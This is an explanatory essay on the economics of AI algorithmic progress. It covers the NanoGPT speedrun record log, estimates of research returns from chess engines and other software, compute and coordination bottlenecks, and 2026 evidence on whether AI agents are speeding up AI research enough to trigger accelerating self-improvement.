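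*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that capability = A × T is the wrong model and considers an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms advance capability in proportion only while there is enough computation to exploit them. Past that point, a better algorithm achieves nothing until somebody builds more computers. Real ideas probably fall somewhere between this and the simple model. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on faster chips for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. But Epoch says the DeepSeek developers' most useful innovations were ones that work best at scale.

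### Byrnes's decomposition

Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that "algorithmic progress" lumps together five things. The first is improvement in the core learning method, which he estimates at less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer itself. The second is a group of techniques that let models handle long texts, which he considers important but can't quantify.

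His third category is optimisation for particular hardware, such as dividing work among chips or storing numbers with fewer bits. This could yield a 20-fold gain if the first version was careless, but the gain is limited because a chip can't be more than 100% busy and a number can't take less than one bit. When a company buys new chips, the work starts again. If chip use falls from 60% to 40% after an expansion and engineers restore it to 60%, someone might count a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. Multiplying that gain by the growth in computing power counts the same progress twice.

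The fourth is better training data, and the fifth is new abilities, such as long chains of reasoning, that don't fit a measure of efficiency. Because of this division, Byrnes rejects a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that algorithms improve about fourfold a year, or about 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes allows that Amodei may have meant only the recent rate, but thinks Amodei's view still implies a gain of at least 3,000-fold, far more than the core learning method could have contributed.

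Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that it cost about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019 and about $73 to match it in January 2026, a 600-fold fall, or 2.5-fold a year. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, the learning method 5, optimisation 2.5 and better data 8. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to fit, so they show only that his account is possible. He also says that he wrote the post quickly and has no experience of training language models.

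Other recent estimates are much higher because they measure something else. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how fast the computation needed to match an existing capability falls once somebody has reached it. One method gave a 60-fold fall per year and another 16-fold, and the author expected about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. A commenter on its LessWrong copy objected that two models drove the result, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of computation to make up for inefficient algorithms, which would make those models easy to improve on.

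Computation seems to matter most at the frontier. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) describes a study of 809 models released between 2022 and 2025, in which scale explained 80–90% of performance there. Shared algorithmic progress and companies' own techniques mattered more for the smaller models behind the frontier.

### A public record: the NanoGPT speedrun

Many of nanochat's improvements came from *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), a public contest with a dated log. Entrants train a language model to a fixed error on a fixed collection of text as quickly as possible, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model originally had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. The first entry is Karpathy's 45-minute version from 28 May 2024.

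The factor in the table is the previous record time divided by the new one. Later rows come from other accounts of the contest.

| Record | Date | Minutes | Factor | Days since the last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 Jun 2024 | 31.4 | 1.43 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 Oct 2024 | 24.9 | 1.26 | 120 |
| 4 | 11 Oct 2024 | 22.3 | 1.12 | 7 |
| 5 | 14 Oct 2024 | 15.2 | 1.47 | 3 |
| 6 | 18 Oct 2024 | 13.1 | 1.16 | 4 |
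| 7 | 18 Oct 2024 | 12.0 | 1.09 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 Nov 2024 | 10.8 | 1.11 | 16 |
| 9 | 6 Nov 2024 | 8.2 | 1.32 | 3 |
| 10 | 8 Nov 2024 | 7.8 | 1.05 | 2 |
| 11 | 10 Nov 2024 | 7.2 | 1.08 | 2 |
| 12 | 19 Nov 2024 | 5.03 | 1.43 | 9 |
| 13 | 24 Nov 2024 | 4.66 | 1.08 | 5 |
| 14 | 4 Dec 2024 | 4.41 | 1.06 | 10 |
| 15 | 8 Dec 2024 | 3.95 | 1.12 | 4 |
| 16 | 10 Dec 2024 | 3.80 | 1.04 | 2 |
| 17 | 17 Dec 2024 | 3.57 | 1.06 | 7 |
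| 18 | 4 Jan 2025 | 3.40 | 1.05 | 18 |
| 19 | 13 Jan 2025 | 3.14 | 1.08 | 9 |
| 20 | 16 Jan 2025 | 2.99 | 1.05 | 3 |
| 21 | 26 Jan 2025 | 2.93 | 1.02 | 10 |
| 22–77 | to March 2026 | 1.43 | 1.013 on average | about 7 on average |
| A student record | May 2026 | 1.35 | 1.007 | |
| Latest | June 2026 | 1.29 | 1.03 | |

The organisers changed the timing rules after record 21, which raised that record's time to 2.997 minutes, so the average for later records starts from that figure.

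The early gains multiplied almost perfectly. Training time is the number of word fragments the model reads times the time per fragment. By early 2025 the model needed 0.73 billion fragments instead of 10 billion, a factor of 13.7, and the time per fragment had fallen by a factor of about 1.1. Together, these two factors account for the 15-fold speed-up from 45 minutes to 3.

Later records brought smaller gains but did not become rarer. The average gain was 20% for the first ten improvements, 9% for the next ten and 1.3% for the next 56. Those last 56 records together doubled training speed, whereas gains of 9% each would have made training about 150 times as fast. Across the same three groups, the average wait between records fell from 17 days to 8 and then to about 7, though a single gap of 120 days accounts for most of the first figure. In Kortum's theory with a Pareto tail, by contrast,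 records keep their average size and become rarer unless research grows.

The decline also appears in absolute terms. If A is the number of training runs a machine can complete in an hour, the average record added 0.7 runs per hour in the first group, 1.2 in the second and 0.4 in the third. The ideas in the third group therefore added less than they would have if every idea added a constant amount to A.

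But a single record can combine several changes, as record 5 did, and contestants may have become more willing to submit small changes. The growth rate doesn't depend on how people divide their work into records. Log growth in speed averaged 1.1% a day over the first eight months and about 0.2% a day from then until March 2026.

Progress also came in bursts within that second period. The record stayed close to three minutes until July 2025 and then fell by 20% in three months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the time saved by sixteen of the changes, ranging from half a second to four seconds each.

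### Where the ideas came from

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, classified all 77 speedrun records up to March 2026 by where the idea came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas by a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the speedrun by a factor of 1.6. Only one of the first twenty records came from an invention, the Muon optimiser, a method of adjusting the model's parameters that developers later used in much larger models. A third of the later records came from inventions.

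Much of the contestants' early speed came from catching up with years of work by thousands of researchers elsewhere, so counting only the contestants leaves out most of the effort behind those gains. METR reports that Whitfill and Gundlach each estimated progress since GPT-2 in 2019 at about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year in the number of operations. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, used the speedrun for this because its records are well documented.

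The fixed model size also rules out gains that appear only in larger models, and some gains may not carry over to larger models. The version from 18 October 2024 trained between 3.4 and 3.8 times as fast as the one at the start. Jordan reports that it cut the cost of training a model with 1.5 billion parameters by a factor of 2.5. The larger model had to match GPT-2 on a different test, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that part of the gain disappeared with scale.

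### More contestants, some of them machines

More people took part as progress slowed. Jordan worked on each of the first nine improvements, and the log up to record 21 names eleven people, including Karpathy. By March 2026 METR counted 36 contributors. Nobody recorded how many hours they spent or how many others tried and failed, so the growth in effort is unknown. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) describes how three Yale students ran dozens of failed experiments before finding a change that saved 0.6 seconds, which gives some idea of the work behind a late record.

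In July 2026 METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. It also spent more than $10,000 on AI agents, and estimated that they were more cost-effective than people only for budgets below a threshold somewhere between $0 and $3,000.

The log lists AI agents, each with a human co-contributor, for four records set between late 2025 and early 2026. METR judged none of the four ideas to be deep, though one agent found that the software had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. This doesn't show that agents have shallower ideas than people, because four records are too few and most of the recent human ideas weren't deep either. METR couldn't tell how much the people had guided the agents or how many attempts had failed.

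Agents have since done better. In May 2026, Prime Intellect ran them on a separate track of the contest, where the goal is to use the fewest training steps, and they reached 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. They were good at adjusting settings and combining known methods, but struggled to invent new ones and relied on human records to keep improving. In June, Wang (2026) reported that an AI system from the company Recursive had cut the main record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34. That 3% gain is more than twice the average for records 22 to 77, but 19 of the first 20 records brought larger gains.

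## What a fixed research staff can achieve in AI

When AI agents help improve AI software, a laboratory can do more research each year without hiring anyone. "A fixed research staff" might then mean a fixed number of people working without AI, or a fixed number of people plus a growing number of AI researchers. These two cases lead to very different growth, but people often confuse them.

### When researchers improve with the software

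Jones's equation implies that, without help from AI, a constant research staff makes performance grow as a power of time. The growth rate of performance, A, is proportional to 1/A^β, so each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a toy model to show what changes when AI does the research. A fixed set of computers starts out running one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the growing team needs three months and then four and a half, so progress slows. But if each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and efficiency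 becomes infinite after eight months. Between these cases, if each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last, every doubling takes two months and growth is exponential.

Jones's equation gives the general rule. If the number of effective researchers is proportional to A, then doubling A multiplies S^λ by 2^λ and A^β by 2^β. The growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), and therefore

**each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.**

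Growth is exponential if β equals λ, that is, if the returns to research, r, equal 1. It speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

The table compares the two cases for λ = 0.7 and three values of β. The first doubling takes six months in every case.

| β | r | People only: 32-fold gain | People only: 1,024-fold gain | AI researchers: 32-fold gain | AI researchers: 1,024-fold gain |
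|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 15.5 years | 512 years | 4.0 years | 15 years |
| 0.7 | 1 | 8.3 years | 102 years | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 5.6 years | 37 years | 1.9 years | 2.9 years |

With AI researchers, each doubling of performance takes 23% longer than the previous one when β is 1, the same time when β is 0.7, and 13% less time when β is 0.5. When β is 0.5, the formula gives infinite performance after 3.9 years, so it must stop applying before then.

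At r = 1, growth is exponential because effective research effort grows with the software's efficiency. By the time the software is 1,024 times as efficient, the laboratory has 1,024 times as many effective researchers as it started with, even if it never hired anyone. If research effort were constant, exponential growth would require β = 0, as in Romer's model.

Estimates of r are also less useful for predicting the progress of a fixed human staff than that of AI researchers. r is 1 whether λ and β are both 1 or both 0.5, and AI researchers would produce exponential growth in either case. With a fixed human staff, each doubling would take twice as long as the one before if both values are 1, but only 41% longer if both are 0.5.

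Progress can be fast for a while even if r is below 1. Forethought considers a case where r = 0.7, no work is duplicated (λ = 1) and the first doubling takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in less than a year, after which progress slows further.

### Estimating r from past research

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of performance by the growth rate of research. This is correct if both have been growing steadily for a long time. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, show how misleading the estimate can be when they haven't.

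Erdil and colleagues' best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose contributors test each proposed change by having versions of the program play each other. They measured research by the number of tests per day and progress by the program's Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses. They then converted Elo gains into equivalent gains in speed, with about 99 points counting as a doubling of speed.

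Between 2013 and 2024 the program's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives r = 2.4. Erdil and colleagues then fitted Jones's equation to 255 measurements, allowing for random jumps like the one in 2020, when the program began using a small neural network to judge positions. They estimated λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, which gives r = 0.83. With these values, 23% more tests each year would support steady efficiency growth of 19% a year. Dividing the growth rates overestimates r because it treats the faster growth of those years as permanent.

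Because λ is low, doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by only 31%. If the number of tests stayed constant, each doubling of efficiency would take 39% longer than the last. If the number of tests rose in proportion to efficiency, each doubling would take about 6% longer.

For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress. They measured research effort by counting the people publishing papers in each field, and combined these figures with a broad initial guess for r, from 0.03 to 37.

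| Software | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.8 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

The chess range is calculated from the standard error. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, and progress here means the program needs less practice to reach the same score.

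Later estimates are no more precise. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) reports that Davidson and Houlden estimated r for AI software at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses 1 because, by its estimates, algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year.

### Why the data can't place r above or below 1

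Every range in the table except the one for SAT solvers includes 1, and the true uncertainty is larger because the ranges don't account for possible errors in the data or the equation. For SAT solvers, Erdil and colleagues assumed that efficiency doubled every two years, based on a study that found algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. Katja Grace found growth of 5–15% a year in solver competitions. Dividing that by the same growth in researchers would give an r between about 0.6 and 1.7 instead of 4.2.

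For linear programming, using a different record of progress could instead raise the estimate of r. Erdil and colleagues used a ninefold gain from 1998 to 2018, for which the simple method gives r = 1.5. Robert Bixby's record from 1988 to 2004 shows much faster progress, and the same method gives r of about 7 if the number of researchers grew at the same rate in both periods.

Deciding whose research to count is just as hard. People who improve language models also use ideas from computer vision and university laboratories. Suppose efficiency grows by 80% a year, the number of specialists by 60% and the number of researchers in all related fields by 30%. Then r is 1.3 if only the specialists count and 2.7 if everyone does. Erdil and colleagues note that narrow counts often grow much faster in a new field because they start from a few people. Counts of researchers also leave out the computers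 they use for experiments.

Like the data on chips, the data on the American economy aren't enough to distinguish λ from β. In Bloom and colleagues' figures, productivity and research effort rise together so closely that 67 years of data are about as useful for this as three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out λ = 0, so anyone who believes research drives productivity needs other evidence.

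The chess data show a statistically significant effect of testing on progress. However, volunteers may run more tests when they have promising ideas. The ideas would then cause both the extra tests and the progress, and λ could be lower than it appears.

### The case that r exceeds 1

Forethought argues that r for AI software should be higher than the 1.4 estimated for computer vision, because estimates of training efficiency leave out improvements that developers make after training, such as giving a model tools or better instructions. These gains multiply with the gains from training. If doubling research effort doubles both training efficiency and the value of what developers do afterwards, the software improves fourfold and r is 2 instead of 1.

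Forethought thinks these omitted gains might raise r by up to a factor of two, and that abilities earlier models lacked altogether might raise it by another factor of two. It estimates that r is between 1 and 4 overall, and lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 after allowing for a fixed amount of hardware.

The argument for counting the omitted gains is sound, but the adjustments are guesses. There is no obvious way to express a new ability as an efficiency gain, because no amount of computation would have produced it with the old software. Forethought counts it as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the model, but nobody has measured this. Some omitted gains may also have taken a lot of extra work, which would have to count as research effort.

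r must eventually fall, since there is presumably a limit to what software can do on a fixed set of computers. Forethought sees no reason why this limit should be just above human ability. It points out that AI systems able to replace human researchers will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses in growing up, which suggests a lot of room for improvement. Progress could therefore continue for a long time, but this doesn't show that r would stay above 1 throughout.

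### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers can write programs quickly but still need computers to test them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest went to experiments. If a laboratory runs twice as many AI researchers but can't run more experiments, progress may not speed up much.

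In a common formula for combining two inputs, each input's effect depends on its share of spending, if the laboratory spends efficiently. The same paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of developing a model. If computing makes up the other two thirds, doubling the number of researchers without adding computers raises research effort by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 1.26. In the earlier example with λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, each doubling would then take 20% more time than the last, instead of 13% less. Progress would slow unless r were at least 3.

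Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs. If an algorithm halves the computation needed to train a model of a given quality, researchers can train twice as many such models on the same computers. The number of experiments they can run then grows with A, just as the supply of AI researchers does, and the boundary stays at r = 1.

This works only if small experiments are informative enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, which suggests they can be. But the Transformer's advantage over older designs was much smaller in small models, so researchers who ran only small experiments might underrate the ideas that matter most. If researchers always had to test ideas at the largest scale their computers allowed, more efficient algorithms would give them better test models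 but no more experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu used changes in the relative cost of labour and computing to estimate how easily one can replace the other. They found that labour could make up for a shortage of computing if experiments didn't have to grow with the largest models, but was a poor substitute if they did. They couldn't determine from their data how large a useful experiment has to be.

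The largest models can take months to train, and an AI researcher can't use its successor until training finishes. Forethought suggests spending part of each efficiency gain on faster training. If efficiency rose 30-fold, a laboratory could train a new model in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for making it more capable. This would let progress keep accelerating, but each new model's capability would rise more slowly than training efficiency.

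Computing power probably won't stay fixed, because AI could also help to design and manufacture chips. Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that software improvements alone could sustain accelerating progress, and about a 65% chance that improvements in chip technology alone could. These are judgements about what is technically possible, and they leave out regulation and other human decisions that might slow progress.

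### Research that can't be divided

Even with enough computers, a laboratory may not be able to use a million AI researchers at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory that hires an enormous number of engineers. They couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them before starting the next round.

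In Jones's equation with λ = 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, and a trillion times as many make it a million times as fast. Each extra researcher helps less than the one before, but enough of them could produce any amount of progress in any amount of time. Trammell argues that this is implausible because, at any given time, a laboratory's tools and methods limit how many researchers it can use productively.

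Suppose a laboratory could coordinate at most 1,000 AI researchers. Once it reached that number, adding more would contribute nothing, and performance would grow as a power of time, as it does with a fixed human staff. Growth would stay exponential or faster only if the limit rose. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the limit would have to rise by at least 64% each time the software doubled in efficiency.

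In Trammell's account, an explosion can still happen if coordination improves fast enough. The explosion proceeds as in the usual models if coordination keeps up with the number of researchers, and more slowly if coordination falls somewhat behind. If coordination improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones because they can start with the same knowledge and share results without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time increase in the number of researchers that can work together. However, copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred copies of Einstein might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr did.

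The low λ for Stockfish is some evidence that parallel work has sharply diminishing returns, even when contributors can run thousands of tests independently. But most of those tests were of ideas that people had thought of. A shortage of ideas might have caused the low returns, and AI researchers could relieve that shortage.

### What AI contributed by 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, estimates whether AI already helps enough to make progress accelerate by itself. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. The calculation multiplies three quantities:

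r × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit rise in ln A.

Progress keeps accelerating on its own if the product is above 1. The paper takes r as 1 and the last quantity as 6.5, so each index point must raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

To estimate the actual effect, it uses a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said the company's Claude models made them about four times as productive, by their own estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when estimates of the benefit to engineers weren't clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, AI would have had to make research about twelve times as productive.

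The fourfold figure is self-reported and, according to the paper, very likely too high. Engineers' productivity also differs from research effort, since faster programming doesn't provide more computers for experiments. Both problems suggest that the true effect is below 9%.

But the threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on r. The paper's value of 1 for r assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. The paper also cites a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho that AI software as a whole improves tenfold a year. At that rate, with the same growth in research effort, r would be 2.1 and the threshold 7%, so a 9% effect would be enough. With Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 2.5-fold progress a year at the frontier, the threshold would be 18%. In METR (2026), two of the paper's authors describe the calculation as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

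AI companies' staff has been far from fixed. The paper cites estimates that the leading laboratories' staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while the world's supply of AI chips grew 3.3-fold a year. If r and λ are both 1 and efficiency is initially tripling every year, a laboratory that froze its staff and computers and got no help from AI would improve its algorithms 12-fold in ten years, compared with 59,000-fold if the tripling continued. If λ were 0.5 instead, the gain would be 42-fold.

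The companies' own reports suggest that AI is helping more than it used to. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it is handing more AI development to AI systems and that this speeds up its work, but that no system can yet develop its own successor without people. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Anthropic also reports that each of its engineers added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, its Mythos Preview model did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for its 2025 models.

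OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI programming had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that its researchers find such tools worth the computing power, but the share may still be small if it started close to zero. All of these figures are self-reported, and none measures progress in algorithms, since an engineer who adds eight times as much code hasn't necessarily found eight times as many improvements.

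Technical workers in METR's survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. But an earlier study by Becker and colleagues found that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive, so widespread use may not mean faster work.

METR's speedrun experiment measured actual improvements. Agents could compete with people only on small budgets, because their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) suggests that agents do best where they can cheaply try many small changes, such as different instructions for a model. They have more trouble with the main stage of training, where testing a change at full scale is expensive.

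If AI speeds up only some kinds of research, progress may accelerate for a time and then slow down. By Amdahl's law, the parts of training that agents can't improve would eventually make up most of its cost.

### Measuring r by experiment

Past records can't separate the effect of research from that of everything else that was growing at the same time, so measuring it would require deliberately varying the amount of research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, with AI agents supplying some of the labour because using only people would be expensive. Trammell suggests having larger and larger groups of agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun for a fixed time to see how quickly extra agents stop helping.

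To measure r, the test would also have to vary the starting point. If one group of agents speeds up a training program by 1% in a week and a group four times as large speeds it up by 2%, then λ is 0.5. If the original group achieves only 0.7% when it starts with a program that is already twice as fast, then β is also about 0.5 and r is about 1. Repeating the test with different computing budgets would show whether a shortage of ideas or of experiments limited the agents' progress.

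An AI company could take starting points from old versions of its own unpublished training software rather than from the speedrun's public log, because agents that had read the log would already know many of the later improvements. The company would then need to test the agents' best changes on a much larger model, since an improvement that works only in small models wouldn't help produce better AI researchers.
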